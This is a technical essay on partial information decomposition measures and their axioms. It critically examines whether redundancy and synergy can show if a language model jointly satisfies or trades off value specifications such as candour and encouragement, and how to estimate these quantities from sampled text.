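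Shared exclusions, the measure of Makkeh and colleagues, is easiest to understand with two observers, one of whom sees only V1 and the other only V2. If they see v1 and v2, both know that "V1 is v1 or V2 is v2" is true. Redundancy is the information that this shared knowledge gives about the true outcome:

r = log₂ (p(y | V1 = v1 or V2 = v2) / p(y)), averaged over cases.

In the copy, suppose both sources are 0. Both observers know that at least one source is 0, which rules out (1,1) and leaves three equally likely outcomes. The probability of the true outcome, (0,0), rises from ¼ to ⅓, so r = log₂(4/3) = 0.415, and by symmetry r is the same for every outcome. Each source then has 1 − 0.415 = 0.585 bits of unique information, and S = 2 − 0.415 − 2 × 0.585 = 0.415.

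In AND, the amount varies with the source values. When both sources are 0, the shared knowledge raises the probability of Y = 0 from ¾ to 1, which contributes 0.415 bits. When both are 1, it raises the probability of Y = 1 from ¼ to ⅓, which also contributes 0.415 bits. When V1 is 0 and V2 is 1, the observers share only the knowledge that V1 is 0 or V2 is 1. This lowers the probability of Y = 0 from ¾ to ⅔ and contributes −0.170 bits. The case where V1 is 1 and V2 is 0 contributes the same amount. The average is (0.415 + 0.415 − 0.170 − 0.170) / 4 = 0.123 bits. Each source has 0.189 bits of unique information, and S = 0.311 bits.

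The main objection to shared exclusions is that redundancy itself can be negative. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that in exclusive-or, neither source alone gives any information about Y, yet R is −0.585 bits. If both sources are 0, the shared knowledge leaves (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) possible. Y is 0 in only one of these, so the probability of its true value falls from ½ to ⅓. The other atoms are 0.585 bits of unique information for each source and 0.415 bits of synergy, so exclusive-or is pure synergy only under definitions that rule out this kind of result.

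### Usefulness in every decision

Kolchinsky's measure depends on the Blackwell order, a ranking of sources from statistical decision theory. V1 ranks at least as high as V2 if a person who sees V1 can do at least as well as one who sees V2 in every decision whose payoff depends on Y. Blackwell's theorem gives an equivalent condition: someone could imitate V2 by adding noise to V1. Formally, there must be probabilities k(v2|v1), the same for every y, such that

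p(v2|y) = Σ k(v2|v1) p(v1|y),

summing over v1. A careless clerk's record of a coin toss ranks below an accurate record, because anyone with the accurate one could introduce the same errors. Many pairs have no ranking. In the copy, V1 is better for a bet on the plot hole and V2 for a bet on the praise.

Kolchinsky defines redundancy as the most information that any signal Z can carry about Y while ranking no higher than either source:

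R = max I(Z;Y), over every Z that ranks at or below both V1 and V2.

In the copy example, only a signal with no information about Y ranks below both sources, so R = 0, each source has 1 bit of unique information and S = 0. In the AND example, the two sources have the same relationship with Y, so each ranks at or below the other and either can serve as Z. That gives R = 0.311, no unique information and S = 0.5.

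The definition extends to any number of sources and has a clear meaning for decisions, but R can change abruptly. When V1 and V2 always agree and Y records both, R is 1 bit. If they disagree once in a thousand runs, R drops to zero, because no informative signal then ranks below both V1 and V2.

Correlated sources cause another difficulty. If V1 and V2 agree nine times in ten, each carries 1 bit about Y = (V1,V2), and the pair carries 1.469 bits. Kolchinsky's redundancy is zero, so the usual equations make synergy −0.531 bits. Kolchinsky avoids this negative value by defining synergy separately, as the information the pair carries beyond that carried by the least informative signal that ranks at or above both sources. Synergy is then zero, but the atoms add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits, more than the 1.469 bits the pair carries.

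Here are the atoms for all seven measures, using the usual equations. The two sources have equal unique information in both cases, so U stands for the unique information of either source.

| Definition | Copy: R | U | S | AND: R | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Common change in surprisal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
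| Specificity and ambiguity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| Blackwell order | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

R + 2U + S is 2 in each copy and 0.811 in each AND, apart from rounding. Four of the definitions agree on AND, but this is weak evidence that they are right. All four give zero unique information whenever the two sources have the same relationship with the target, so they could hardly disagree on AND.

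New definitions have not ended the disagreement. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2024), in *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition*, borrow an idea from causal analysis and present their formula as the first to satisfy all of Williams and Beer's axioms. Liardi and colleagues find that the formula violates one of the axioms because it can assign unique information to identical sources. For example, suppose one coin switches both specifications on or off, and the model names the plot hole in 90% of runs with them and 10% without. Each source carries 0.531 bits, all of which should be redundant because the sources are identical. The formula instead assigns 0.320 bits to redundancy, 0.211 bits to each source's unique information, and −0.211 bits to synergy.

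### Four reasonable properties

Researchers often defend a definition by the properties it satisfies. Much of the argument is about four of them.

The identity property is Harder and colleagues' answer to I_min. If the target is just a record of the two sources, redundancy should equal the information the sources have about each other:

R(V1,V2; (V1,V2)) = I(V1;V2).

A weaker version of the identity property, independent identity, requires only that redundancy be zero when the target is a copy of two independent sources. BROJA satisfies both versions, while Kolchinsky's measure and common change in surprisal satisfy only the weaker one.

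Finn and Lizier reject even the weaker version, using the example of a race between four horses that are equally likely to win. Two horses are black and two are white, and each colour has one male and one female jockey. A tip about the winner's colour rules out two horses, and so does a tip about the sex of its jockey. Either tip raises the true winner's probability from ¼ to ½, so at fair odds the two are worth the same to a gambler. The payout doesn't depend on which losing horses a tip rules out, so Finn and Lizier count the two tips as the same information. An obvious objection is that a gambler who has heard one tip still profits from the other. Their decomposition counts that extra profit as a bit of synergy, but this is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks of redundancy as repetition.

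Invariance under relabelling means that the atoms do not change if someone renames the outcomes, for example by calling the four outcomes of the copy A, B, C and D instead of 00, 01, 10 and 11. Matthias and colleagues consider this the hardest property to give up, because uncertainty about tomorrow's weather should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. All 19 definitions satisfy it. AND and OR therefore have the same atoms, since swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns one into the other.

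However, relabelling is hard to reconcile with the identity property. Once the outcomes are relabelled A to D, nothing about the target shows that it consists of one part from V1 and another from V2. Chicharro, whose work Liardi and colleagues discuss, would keep independent identity and let the labels matter.

Non-negative atoms are attractive because an amount of information that someone can send or use cannot be negative. I_min, MMI and BROJA give non-negative atoms for two sources. The pointwise measures can give negative atoms, which their supporters interpret as misinformation.

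The target chain rule lets an analyst deal with a complicated target one part at a time. If Y = (Y1,Y2), then

R(V1,V2;Y) = R(V1,V2;Y1) + R(V1,V2;Y2|Y1).

Ordinary mutual information obeys the same kind of rule. The rule is useful for studying whole replies because it makes the redundancy about a reply's content and tone equal to the redundancy about its content plus the redundancy about its tone once the content is known. Of the 19 definitions, only the specificity-and-ambiguity and shared-exclusions definitions satisfy it.

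### Why no definition has them all

Matthias and colleagues prove that non-negative atoms, the target chain rule and invariance under relabelling are incompatible, even with two sources. The short story can illustrate their proof. Suppose the model names the plot hole exactly when it has the candour specification, and ends with a question when it has one of the two specifications but not both. The target is these two features together.

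The encouragement specification carries no information about the plot hole, so the sources share none about it. Once we know whether the reply names the hole, we also know whether the candour specification was present, so that specification adds no information about the question. The sources therefore share none at this step either, and total redundancy is zero.

If we keep the same reply and features but start with the question, neither specification alone carries any information about it, so redundancy is zero at this step. Once we know whether the reply ends with a question, we can tell from either specification alone whether it names the plot hole. The two specifications therefore share 1 bit, and total redundancy is 1 bit.

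The proof uses non-negativity only for two elementary requirements: a source with no information about the target shares none of it, and two sources that each determine the target share all of it. It uses invariance only to swap the order of the features. Liardi and colleagues independently prove a closely related result: no measure can satisfy both the chain rule and Williams and Beer's axioms, under which adding a source can never increase redundancy.

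Another conflict arises with three or more sources. Building on a theorem by Rauh and colleagues, Matthias and colleagues show that non-negative atoms, independent identity and invariance under relabelling are incompatible. Let V1 and V2 be independent fair bits, let V3 be their exclusive-or, and let Y record all three. Each source carries 1 bit about Y, but Y has only 2 bits of entropy, because any two entries determine the third. Without overlap, the three sources would carry 3 bits about Y, so if no atom is negative, some pair must overlap. Yet every pair is independent and Y is a relabelled record of that pair, so independent identity requires that no pair overlap.

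This second theorem does not apply to two sources, where BROJA satisfies all three properties. Its proof also relies on a third source that depends on the other two. Tossing a separate coin for each of three specifications would never produce that distribution, so the proof does not rule out a definition that keeps all three properties in such experiments. The chain-rule theorem applies even to independent tosses, because its counterexample consists of exactly two of them.

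A third result, also for two sources, applies to any measure that never gives negative redundancy, satisfies independent identity and never assigns less redundancy to a more detailed target. Under such a measure, independent sources share nothing about the copy, so they also share nothing about AND or any other function of the sources, because the copy determines all of these. This result doesn't apply to BROJA, which violates the last condition. Under BROJA, two independent specifications share 0.311 bits about whether the sample paragraph appears, but nothing about a fuller record that determines whether it appears. An analyst using BROJA could therefore find redundancy in a coarse description of the replies and lose it by describing them in more detail.

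Liardi and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to look for the largest sets of properties that no known theorem rules out. If one keeps Williams and Beer's axioms, dropping the target chain rule is enough to avoid the known conflicts for two sources. For three or more, at least one other property must also be dropped. No existing definition satisfies any of these sets in full, so there may be conflicts that nobody has found.

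### Which properties matter for values

If an experimenter switches two value specifications on and off with separate coin flips, the sources are independent, so any redundancy must come from the way the model responds. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy. It is what someone looking for agreement between values hopes to find, but at least three of the 19 definitions, including a rescaled version of MMI by Goodwell and Kumar, cannot detect it because they always give zero when the sources are independent.

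Independence also limits how large redundancy can be relative to synergy. Co-information equals I(V1;V2) − I(V1;V2|Y). The first term is zero because the sources in this experiment are independent, and the second cannot be negative. Synergy is therefore at least as large as redundancy under any definition that keeps the three equations, however well the two values agree.

Whether independent values should count as redundant depends on the target. If either specification alone makes the model suggest a remedy, the two seem to share some information about the remedy. But they don't seem to share any about the reply as a whole when one controls the criticism and the other controls the praise. This second case favours independent identity, and counts against I_min, MMI and the measure based on specificity and ambiguity.

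A harder test for the measures is a specification that the model ignores. Suppose the model names the plot hole exactly when it has the candour specification, whether or not it also has the encouragement specification. Under I_min, MMI, BROJA, common change in surprisal and Kolchinsky's measure, R = 0 and candour has 1 bit of unique information. Under specificity and ambiguity, R = 1, with nothing unique to candour, −1 bit unique to encouragement and 1 bit of synergy. Under shared exclusions, R = 0.415, with 0.585 bits unique to candour, −0.415 unique to encouragement and 0.415 bits of synergy. Both measures that satisfy the chain rule therefore give positive redundancy even though one specification had no effect. Someone who looked only at R might conclude that the two values agreed.

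Negative atoms can still have a clear meaning. Finn and Lizier describe one source that always reveals a fair coin toss and another that is wrong a quarter of the time. Under their measure, the unreliable source has 1 bit of redundant information and −0.811 bits of unique information, which sum to the 0.189 bits it carries about the toss. Its unique information is negative because only its errors distinguish it from the reliable source. Matthias and colleagues accept such interpretations but put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a measure with negative atoms.

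Negative atoms are easy to misread when they describe values. For example, a negative unique atom for encouragement concerns only how well someone could guess the reply from the encouragement specification, not whether the specification helped or harmed. A reader might wrongly take it as evidence that the specification works against something, perhaps candour.

Few definitions are suitable for three or more values. Eight of the 19, including BROJA, work only for two sources. According to Liardi and colleagues, only I_min, MMI and a measure by Mages and colleagues keep every atom non-negative with three or more sources, and all three violate independent identity, as the theorem requires. Shared exclusions and Kolchinsky's measure extend to any number of sources but allow negative atoms. An analyst who chooses BROJA for two values and then adds a third must change definitions, and the new results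 will not be comparable with the old ones.

### Several definitions or no verdict

Pluralists argue that "redundancy" refers to several different things. BROJA and Kolchinsky's measure are about usefulness in decisions, while shared exclusions is about what two observers both know, so their answers can differ without contradicting each other. Matthias and colleagues defend several conceptions as legitimate and think it would be premature to abandon PID. They point to neural networks in which each neuron learns by adjusting PID quantities, and which learn well even though some of those quantities can be negative. This shows that the quantities are useful for training, but it is weaker evidence that they would correctly diagnose what a model did with its values.

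Liardi and colleagues suggest choosing a definition to suit the purpose. Atoms should not be negative if they are meant to be amounts that someone could transmit, but they can be if they describe changes in belief. It also matters whether the sources help to produce the target or are partial observations of it. Value specifications help to produce the reply, so the interpretation in which two observers guess the reply from the specifications fits less naturally than it would for two sensors measuring the same temperature.

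The copy example gives the strongest reason not to rely on any of these measures. The model's behaviour is completely known, yet the same 2 bits are all unique under three of the definitions in the table, half redundant and half synergistic under three others, and a mixture under shared exclusions. If redundancy and synergy indicated joint satisfaction and unique information indicated sacrifice, the verdict on the model would depend on the definition used. An analyst could also try several definitions and report the one that makes the model look best.

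Pluralism doesn't answer this objection, because a developer who asks whether a model sacrificed encouragement for candour is asking a single question. The analyst would at least have to justify one definition for that question before seeing the results, or show that the verdict holds under every definition that plausibly suits it. In the copy example, the seven definitions agree on little more than that redundancy equals synergy, which co-information already shows.

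## What redundancy and synergy show when values are met or sacrificed

One might take redundancy or synergy to indicate joint satisfaction and unique information to indicate sacrifice. One way to test this interpretation is to invent models whose behaviour makes clear which values they met, and then calculate the atoms. The calculation needs no sampled text, so any mismatch comes from the interpretation rather than the data.

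### Nine models with known behaviour

Suppose every prompt about the short story contains both specifications, and two fair coin flips determine the version of each. The candour specification requires the model either to state the plot hole outright (V1 = 1) or to lead the writer to it with a question (V1 = 0). The encouragement specification requires it either to praise the dialogue (V2 = 1) or to invite a next chapter (V2 = 0). Both versions of each specification are reasonable ways to honour the value, and a reply meets a specification if it follows the version in the prompt.

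These requests concern different features of the reply, so the model can always meet both. In three of the cases below, both specifications instead concern how the reply opens, and each calls for either criticism first (1) or praise first (0). The candour specification might call for criticism first so that the writer cannot miss it, or last so that the writer remembers it. The two specifications then conflict in half the runs, and no reply in those runs can fully meet both.

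The atoms in the table come from BROJA. Critics say that BROJA inflates redundancy, so the important cases are worth checking against other definitions.

| What the model does | What Y records | Total | R | U1 | U2 | S | Are the values met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both | Both features | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both, always |
| Follows candour, defies encouragement | Both features | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Only candour |
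| Follows candour, ignores encouragement | Both features | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Candour always, encouragement by luck |
| Follows one per context | Context and both features | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | One always, the other by luck |
| Adds a sample paragraph if V1 = V2 = 1 | Whether it appears | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Both, always |
| Follows one at random | Opening | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | One fails in every conflict |
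| Compromises in a conflict | Opening, on a three-point scale | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Neither fully in a conflict |
| Opens with criticism if the two disagree | Opening | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No better than chance |
| Never changes | Anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on its habits |

### Satisfaction that looks like sacrifice

The model in the top row fully satisfies both specifications, making it the clearest case of joint satisfaction in the table. Its replies are the two-bit copy from the comparison of definitions, so BROJA assigns 1 bit of unique information to each specification and none to redundancy or synergy. This result could easily be mistaken for a sign of sacrifice.

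An obvious correction is to look at both unique atoms. If each specification has plenty of unique information, the model may honour both, and if only one does, the model may have dropped the other. This works for the model that follows candour and always invites a next chapter, whatever the encouragement specification asks, because candour has 1 bit of unique information and encouragement has none.

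The correction fails for a model that follows one specification per context. Suppose a fair coin again decides whether each story is a first draft or a final draft. The model follows the candour specification on first drafts, where it always invites a next chapter, and the encouragement specification on final drafts, where it always raises the plot hole with a question. Y consists of the kind of draft and both features. Each specification determines one feature in half the runs, so it carries half a bit, and the pair carries 1 bit.

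Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) prove in *Quantifying unique information* that BROJA's search over distributions can treat each outcome of Y separately. Here each outcome fixes the value of one of the two specifications. If an outcome fixes V1 at 1, for example, there is only one way to pair V1 with the possible values of V2, so the original distribution is the only candidate. Its co-information is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Redundancy and synergy are therefore zero, and each specification has half a bit of unique information.

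The proportions are the same as for the model that follows both specifications, with half the information unique to candour and half to encouragement. Only the total differs, at 1 bit instead of 2. Percentages are a natural way to compare models of different sizes or replies of different lengths, but here they would not distinguish a model that always follows both specifications from one that follows only one in each reply.

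I_min, which critics fault for how it treats the copy, separates these two models. It splits the 2 bits of the compliant model equally between redundancy and synergy, but assigns only unique information to the other model, because no outcome of Y depends on both specifications. MMI does not separate them, since it gives equal redundancy and synergy in both cases.

### Proportions that match when the behaviour doesn't

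Suppose Y records whether the reply includes a sample paragraph that repairs the plot hole using the writer's own dialogue. The model adds this paragraph only when the prompt asks for both a plain statement of the flaw and praise of the dialogue, so Y is the AND of the two requests. In the other runs, the model does what both specifications ask in ordinary sentences, which Y does not record. Every reply satisfies both values, and BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

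The model that follows one specification at random chooses its opening using a hidden coin that Y does not record. It follows candour in half of the runs, and in half of the rest encouragement requires the same opening, so the opening matches the candour specification in three quarters of the runs. Candour therefore carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits about the opening, and so does encouragement. When the two specifications agree, the opening is certain, and when they disagree, both openings are equally likely. That leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so the pair carries 0.5 bits. Both specifications have the same relationship with the opening, so under BROJA neither has any unique information. Redundancy is 0.189 bits and synergy is 0.5 − 0.189 = 0.311 bits.

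Both models have 38% redundancy and 62% synergy, to the nearest percentage point. But one model satisfies both values in every reply, while the other fails one value whenever the two conflict.

The two models also resemble each other under a different definition of unique information from BROJA's. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield, 2017) starts with independent variables, restores the relationships among them in every possible order, and takes the smallest difference that adding the link between one source and the target makes to the joint information. For the sample paragraph, this gives R = 0.082, 0.230 bits of unique information for each specification, and S = 0.270. For the hidden coin, it gives R = 0.046, 0.143 bits of unique information for each specification, and S = 0.168. The amounts are quite different from BROJA's, but the two models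 again have nearly equal proportions, with 57% of the information unique and about a third synergistic.

Shared exclusions distinguishes the hidden coin from AND. It gives the hidden coin 0.208 bits of redundancy, −0.019 bits of unique information for each specification and 0.330 bits of synergy, which is very different from its result for AND. But this does not make the tempting reading correct, because AND can also be a case of sacrifice. Suppose both specifications concern the opening, and the model opens with criticism only when both specify it. It then fails one specification in every conflict. Its probabilities are the same as those for the sample paragraph, so every definition must give the two models the same atoms.

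A compromising model produces a similar mixture. It follows the specifications when they agree, and when they conflict, it opens with a sentence that is half criticism and half praise. Scoring the opening from 0 for pure praise to 2 for pure criticism makes Y equal to V1 + V2. Each specification carries half a bit about this score and the pair carries 1.5 bits, so BROJA gives R = 0.5 and S = 1, making one third of the information redundant and two thirds synergistic. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) reports the same redundancy for an equivalent case that combines AND with exclusive-or. The mixed opening may still be too diluted to meet either specification.

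Synergy can also occur when a model meets its specifications no more often than chance. Suppose two specifications each ask the model to open with either praise or criticism, and it opens with criticism exactly when they disagree. If both ask for criticism, it opens with praise and fails both. If both ask for praise, it meets both. If they disagree, it meets one. When the four combinations are equally likely, the model meets both specifications in a quarter of runs, one in half and neither in a quarter, the same rates that random openings would achieve. Yet the whole bit of information that the specifications provide about the opening is synergy, because only their combination determines how the model opens.

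### One model in five rows

The atoms can depend as much on what the experimenter records as on what the model does. For the model that follows both specifications, the result is pure unique information if Y records both features. If Y records only how the reply treats the plot hole, the result is 1 bit unique to candour, as if the model had ignored encouragement. If Y records whether the reply both states the flaw outright and praises the dialogue, the atoms are those of AND. If Y records how many of these two things the reply does, the atoms are those of the compromising model. If Y records whether the reply does exactly one of them, the result is pure synergy.

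All five results come from the same perfectly compliant replies. Any of these summaries could seem sensible before the experiment, especially the count, which resembles an overall score. So finding synergy does not show that the model combined the values in a clever way, because the synergy may come from how the experimenter summarized the replies.

BROJA's answer also depends on whether the switch between values appears in the reply, in the prompt or nowhere. With the hidden coin, it appears nowhere. If the experimenter finds out which specification the model followed in each run and adds this to Y, the total rises from 0.5 to 1 bit, the redundancy and synergy disappear, and each specification has half a bit of unique information. The prompts could also reveal which value the model will follow, by stating only one specification at a time. Finn and Lizier's counterexample has this structure.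 BROJA classifies half of its information as redundant and half as synergistic, even though a model that followed every stated request would produce the same data.

### Obeying and defying have the same atoms

The second model in the table follows the candour specification but reverses the encouragement specification. It invites a next chapter when told to praise the dialogue, and praises the dialogue when told to invite a next chapter, so Y = (V1, not V2). The encouragement specification still completely determines one feature of the reply, and all the atoms are the same as for the model that follows both specifications.

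None of the existing definitions would help, because Liardi and colleagues found that all 19 are invariant under relabelling, and the two models' replies differ only by a relabelling of the outcomes. For values, though, the labels matter, because they indicate whether the writer got the praise that the specification called for.

The argument extends to any formula that uses only the atoms, including ratios, thresholds, weighted sums and co-information. Take one model that meets both specifications in every run and another that always does the opposite of both. Swapping the labels of both features turns one model's replies into the other's, so the atoms are equal and the formula must give both models the same verdict.

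A definition could give up invariance under relabelling, as Chicharro proposes, and include which part of a reply comes from which specification. That would not obviously show whether the part obeys or defies the specification, because the parts of the contrary model's replies correspond to the specifications just as closely.

Decomposing satisfaction scores instead of replies has the same problem. Suppose a judge passes or fails each of a model's replies on each of two values. For one model, the two results always agree, so half the replies pass both values and half fail both. For another, they always disagree, so half the replies pass only the first value and half pass only the second. The two scores share 1 bit of information in both cases. If the scores are the sources and the pair of scores is the target, the identity property, which BROJA satisfies, makes redundancy 1 bit whether the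 model satisfies both values in half its replies or in none.

### Good behaviour that never changes

A model may be candid and encouraging without being told to be. Suppose the coins again switch the specifications on and off, but the model states the plot hole and praises the dialogue in every run. The replies don't depend on the coins, so the total is 0 bits and every atom is zero. A model that never mentions the plot hole and never encourages also gets all zeros.

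The problem also arises when behaviour is only nearly constant. Suppose one model names the plot hole in 100% of runs with the candour specification and 98% without it. The specification then carries only 0.01 bits of information about whether the model names the hole. If another model names it in 60% of runs with the specification and 10% without, the specification carries 0.21 bits, about twenty times as much, although this model is far less candid. Better training could easily lower the measured information, because the behaviour of a model that has learned a value thoroughly depends less on the specification.

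Whether this counts as a failure depends on the question. Zero is the right answer for an experimenter asking whether a written specification affects the replies, since the specification had no effect. But it does not show whether the replies honour the value, which is the question for someone worried that the value is being sacrificed.

### What can be repaired

Signed scores solve the problem of direction because the judge records whether the reply did what the specification asked, not just which feature it had. A compliant model scores 1 on both values, and the model that defies encouragement scores 1 and 0. However, neither model's scores vary, so the specifications carry no information about them. Only the average scores distinguish the models, and decomposing the scores would add nothing.

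An analyst who wants to keep the atoms could report a signed effect alongside them. This is the rate at which a feature appears when a specification requires it, minus the rate when the specification requires the alternative. The effect is +1 for a specification that the model always follows and −1 for one that it always does the opposite of. But it is +0.5 for both specifications in both the sample paragraph and hidden coin cases, so signed effects distinguish these two models no better than BROJA's proportions do.

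Averaging over contexts also makes a model that alternates between values look as if it serves both. Decomposing the information within each context fixes this. For first drafts, the alternating model has 1 bit unique to candour and nothing else, and for final drafts it has 1 bit unique to encouragement. A model that follows both values has 1 bit unique to each in both contexts. The fix requires knowing which contexts matter. If the model's choice depends on random sampling that nobody records, there are no contexts to separate, and the decomposition can't detect the alternation.

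Keeping the totals also helps with alternation, even when the contexts are unknown. If a model always does what both specifications require about two separate features, those features reveal both coin tosses, so the total must be 2 bits. A lower total therefore shows that the model did not always comply. A total of 2 bits does not show that it did, because the defiant model also reaches 2 bits, as would a model that repeated the wording of each request without following it.

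Totals also depend on how many versions of a specification the experimenter writes. *BROJA-2PID* (2018) presents software for calculating these atoms and tests it on copies of sources with up to 100 values each. With 100 equally likely versions of each specification, a model that followed both would show 6.64 bits of unique information for each. A total is therefore easier to interpret as a share of the specifications' entropy, which is 2 bits in the experiment with two coins.

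The remaining fix is to vary the specifications so that no fixed habit can satisfy them all. A model that always encourages can satisfy a request for encouragement that is switched on and off, so the experimenter could instead ask for praise in some runs and an invitation in others. A model that always praises the dialogue would then meet the request in only half the runs, and zero information would indicate a problem. However, this changes what the experiment measures. Praise and invitations are both encouraging, so the atoms show whether the model follows instructions about how to encourage, and a model that ignores those instructions may still encourage every writer. To test encouragement itself, the experimenter would have to ask for discouraging replies in some runs, and a developer may prefer a model that refuses.

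None of these repairs makes redundancy and synergy a reliable way to tell joint satisfaction from trade-offs. Signed scores and totals can show that a model fell short, and analyzing contexts separately can show where. In each case, the useful information is which specification affects which feature and in what direction, and the split between redundancy and synergy adds little to that.

### Redundancy that comes from the specifications

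So far, separate coin flips have chosen the two specifications, but real specifications are rarely independent. A company might have a strict set of rules and a lenient one, so a strict rule about candour usually comes with a strict rule about encouragement. Or an analyst might use features of the wording as sources, and two documents by the same writer might both say "be specific".

Harder and colleagues distinguish source redundancy, which already exists between the sources, from mechanistic redundancy. The hidden coin's 0.189 bits of redundancy are entirely mechanistic, because only the model's behaviour makes the specifications overlap.

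The same number can arise with no contribution from the model. Suppose the two coins are linked so that V1 and V2 agree in three quarters of prompts, which gives them 0.189 bits of mutual information. The model follows the candour specification and ignores the encouragement specification. The encouragement specification still helps predict how the reply treats the plot hole, because it is correlated with the candour specification. Redundancy is 0.189 bits, candour has 0.811 bits of unique information, and the other atoms are zero. Bertschinger and colleagues show that any definition without negative atoms must give this answer. An analyst who took redundancy as a sign of agreement would wrongly conclude that the model had followed both specifications.

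A fully compliant model gets the same 0.189 bits of redundancy from these linked coins, plus 0.811 bits unique to each specification. Its redundancy doesn't show that it found something the values have in common either.

Source redundancy can also hide differences in behaviour. Harder and colleagues illustrate this with two dice numbered from 0 to 5. The target is the number on one die multiplied by a constant, plus the number on the other. If the dice are independent, a constant of 1 gives the ordinary sum and some redundancy, while a constant of 6 gives no redundancy because each result reveals both dice. If the dice always match, redundancy is about 2.58 bits whatever the constant, so it does not reflect how the target combines the dice.

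The two kinds of redundancy are hard to separate when both are present. Harder and colleagues offer no strict definition and say that the boundary is sometimes unclear. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) proposes defining source redundancy as the part of the redundancy that also appears in the mutual information between the sources. The rest is non-source redundancy, an amount that also appears in the synergy. The model that ignores encouragement has no synergy, so this method correctly attributes all its redundancy to the specifications.

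Choosing each version with a separate coin toss avoids the problem. However, some prompts will then pair versions that no developer would combine, and the model's responses to those prompts may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

In the extreme case, the specifications always conflict. Suppose candour and encouragement each specify whether a reply should open with criticism or praise, and they always specify opposite openings. A model that always follows candour fails encouragement in every reply, but either specification is enough to predict the opening. Each carries 1 bit of information about the opening, and so does the pair, so if no atom is negative, all of that information is redundant. Redundancy that could be read as agreement between the values can therefore result from always sacrificing one of them.

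## Estimating the quantities from text

The atoms of the invented models came from exact probabilities. With a real model, an experimenter has only a sample of replies, and estimating probabilities by counting whole replies gives a meaningless answer.

Suppose the experimenter collects 500 comments on the short story, 125 for each combination of two specifications that coin tosses switch on or off. Comments of a few hundred words almost never match word for word, so each occurs once in the table of counts and identifies both tosses. Each specification then seems to carry 1 bit of information about the comment, and the pair 2 bits. Under BROJA, each has 1 bit of unique information. A model that ignored both specifications would produce the same atoms as one that followed both perfectly. Collecting more comments wouldn't help, because they would also occur only once.

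There are three main ways around this. An experimenter can group similar replies and count the groups, use a language model to calculate how probable each reply is, or replace each reply with a judge model's scores.

### Grouping similar texts

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) groups texts to find repetitive steps in a model's reasoning. The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. If a step only repeats earlier work, its information about the answer should be redundant.

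A single chain of reasoning is only one sample, so the SLIDER method has GPT-4o-mini rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times, changing the numbers but keeping the same steps in the same order. A small language model then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into ten groups. It places ten centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. SLIDER then counts how often each combination of groups occurs and calculates the BROJA atoms from the counts.

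Halder and colleagues score each step by its redundancy minus a multiple of the larger of its unique information and its synergy. On a benchmark annotated to mark redundant steps, this score classified 61.91% of steps correctly, about 10 percentage points more than a direct comparison of embeddings and 13.5 more than a measure based on ordinary mutual information. Using the atoms therefore improves on the simpler measures, but the method still misclassifies more than a third of the steps.

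The experimenter already knows the coin tosses that determined the value specifications, so only the replies need grouping. But if the replies discuss a hundred different stories, the algorithm may group them by story instead of by candour. Collecting many replies to the same story avoids this, as SLIDER does by changing only the numbers, though the result then applies only to that story.

Grouping can also move information between atoms, as the choice of what to record did for the fully compliant model. With four groups, the algorithm could find that model's four kinds of reply and leave all the information unique. With three, it has to merge at least two kinds. Suppose it merges the replies that state the flaw and invite a chapter with those that ask a question and praise the dialogue. The result would be the atoms of the compromising model, including a bit of synergy that was not there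 before. The algorithm makes this choice based on which replies the embedding places close together, and the experimenter may never notice.

### How chance produces synergy

Even with sensible groups, a finite sample makes the specifications look more informative than they are. By chance, some groups will contain more replies from one combination of specifications than from another, and the calculation treats these accidents as dependence. When two variables are unrelated, the average false information in a table of counts is roughly

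(rows − 1)(columns − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where N is the number of samples.

Suppose a model ignores both specifications, and the experimenter sorts 500 of its replies into 50 groups. The table for the pair of specifications has four rows, one for each combination, so the false information is 3 × 49 / (2 × 500 × 0.693) = 0.212 bits. The table for each single specification has two rows, which gives 1 × 49 / (2 × 500 × 0.693) = 0.071 bits. Under MMI, redundancy is the smaller of the two single-specification amounts, 0.071 bits. Neither specification has unique information, and synergy is 0.212 − 0.071 = 0.141 bits.

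These numbers would look like a real finding. A specification that raises the rate at which a model names the plot hole from 10% to 60% also carries about 0.21 bits. The compromising model has exactly the same split of one third redundancy and two thirds synergy, so an analyst who forgot about the bias could mistake noise for a compromise.

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, simulated pairs of neurons responding to stimuli and found that synergy estimates were far more biased than redundancy estimates under BROJA, I_min and MMI. Estimating synergy requires the joint distribution of the target and both sources, so its bias grows with the square of the number of values each source can take, whereas redundancy depends only on the joint distribution of the target with each source separately. In some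 simulations, the true redundancy was larger than the true synergy, but estimates from small samples reversed the order.

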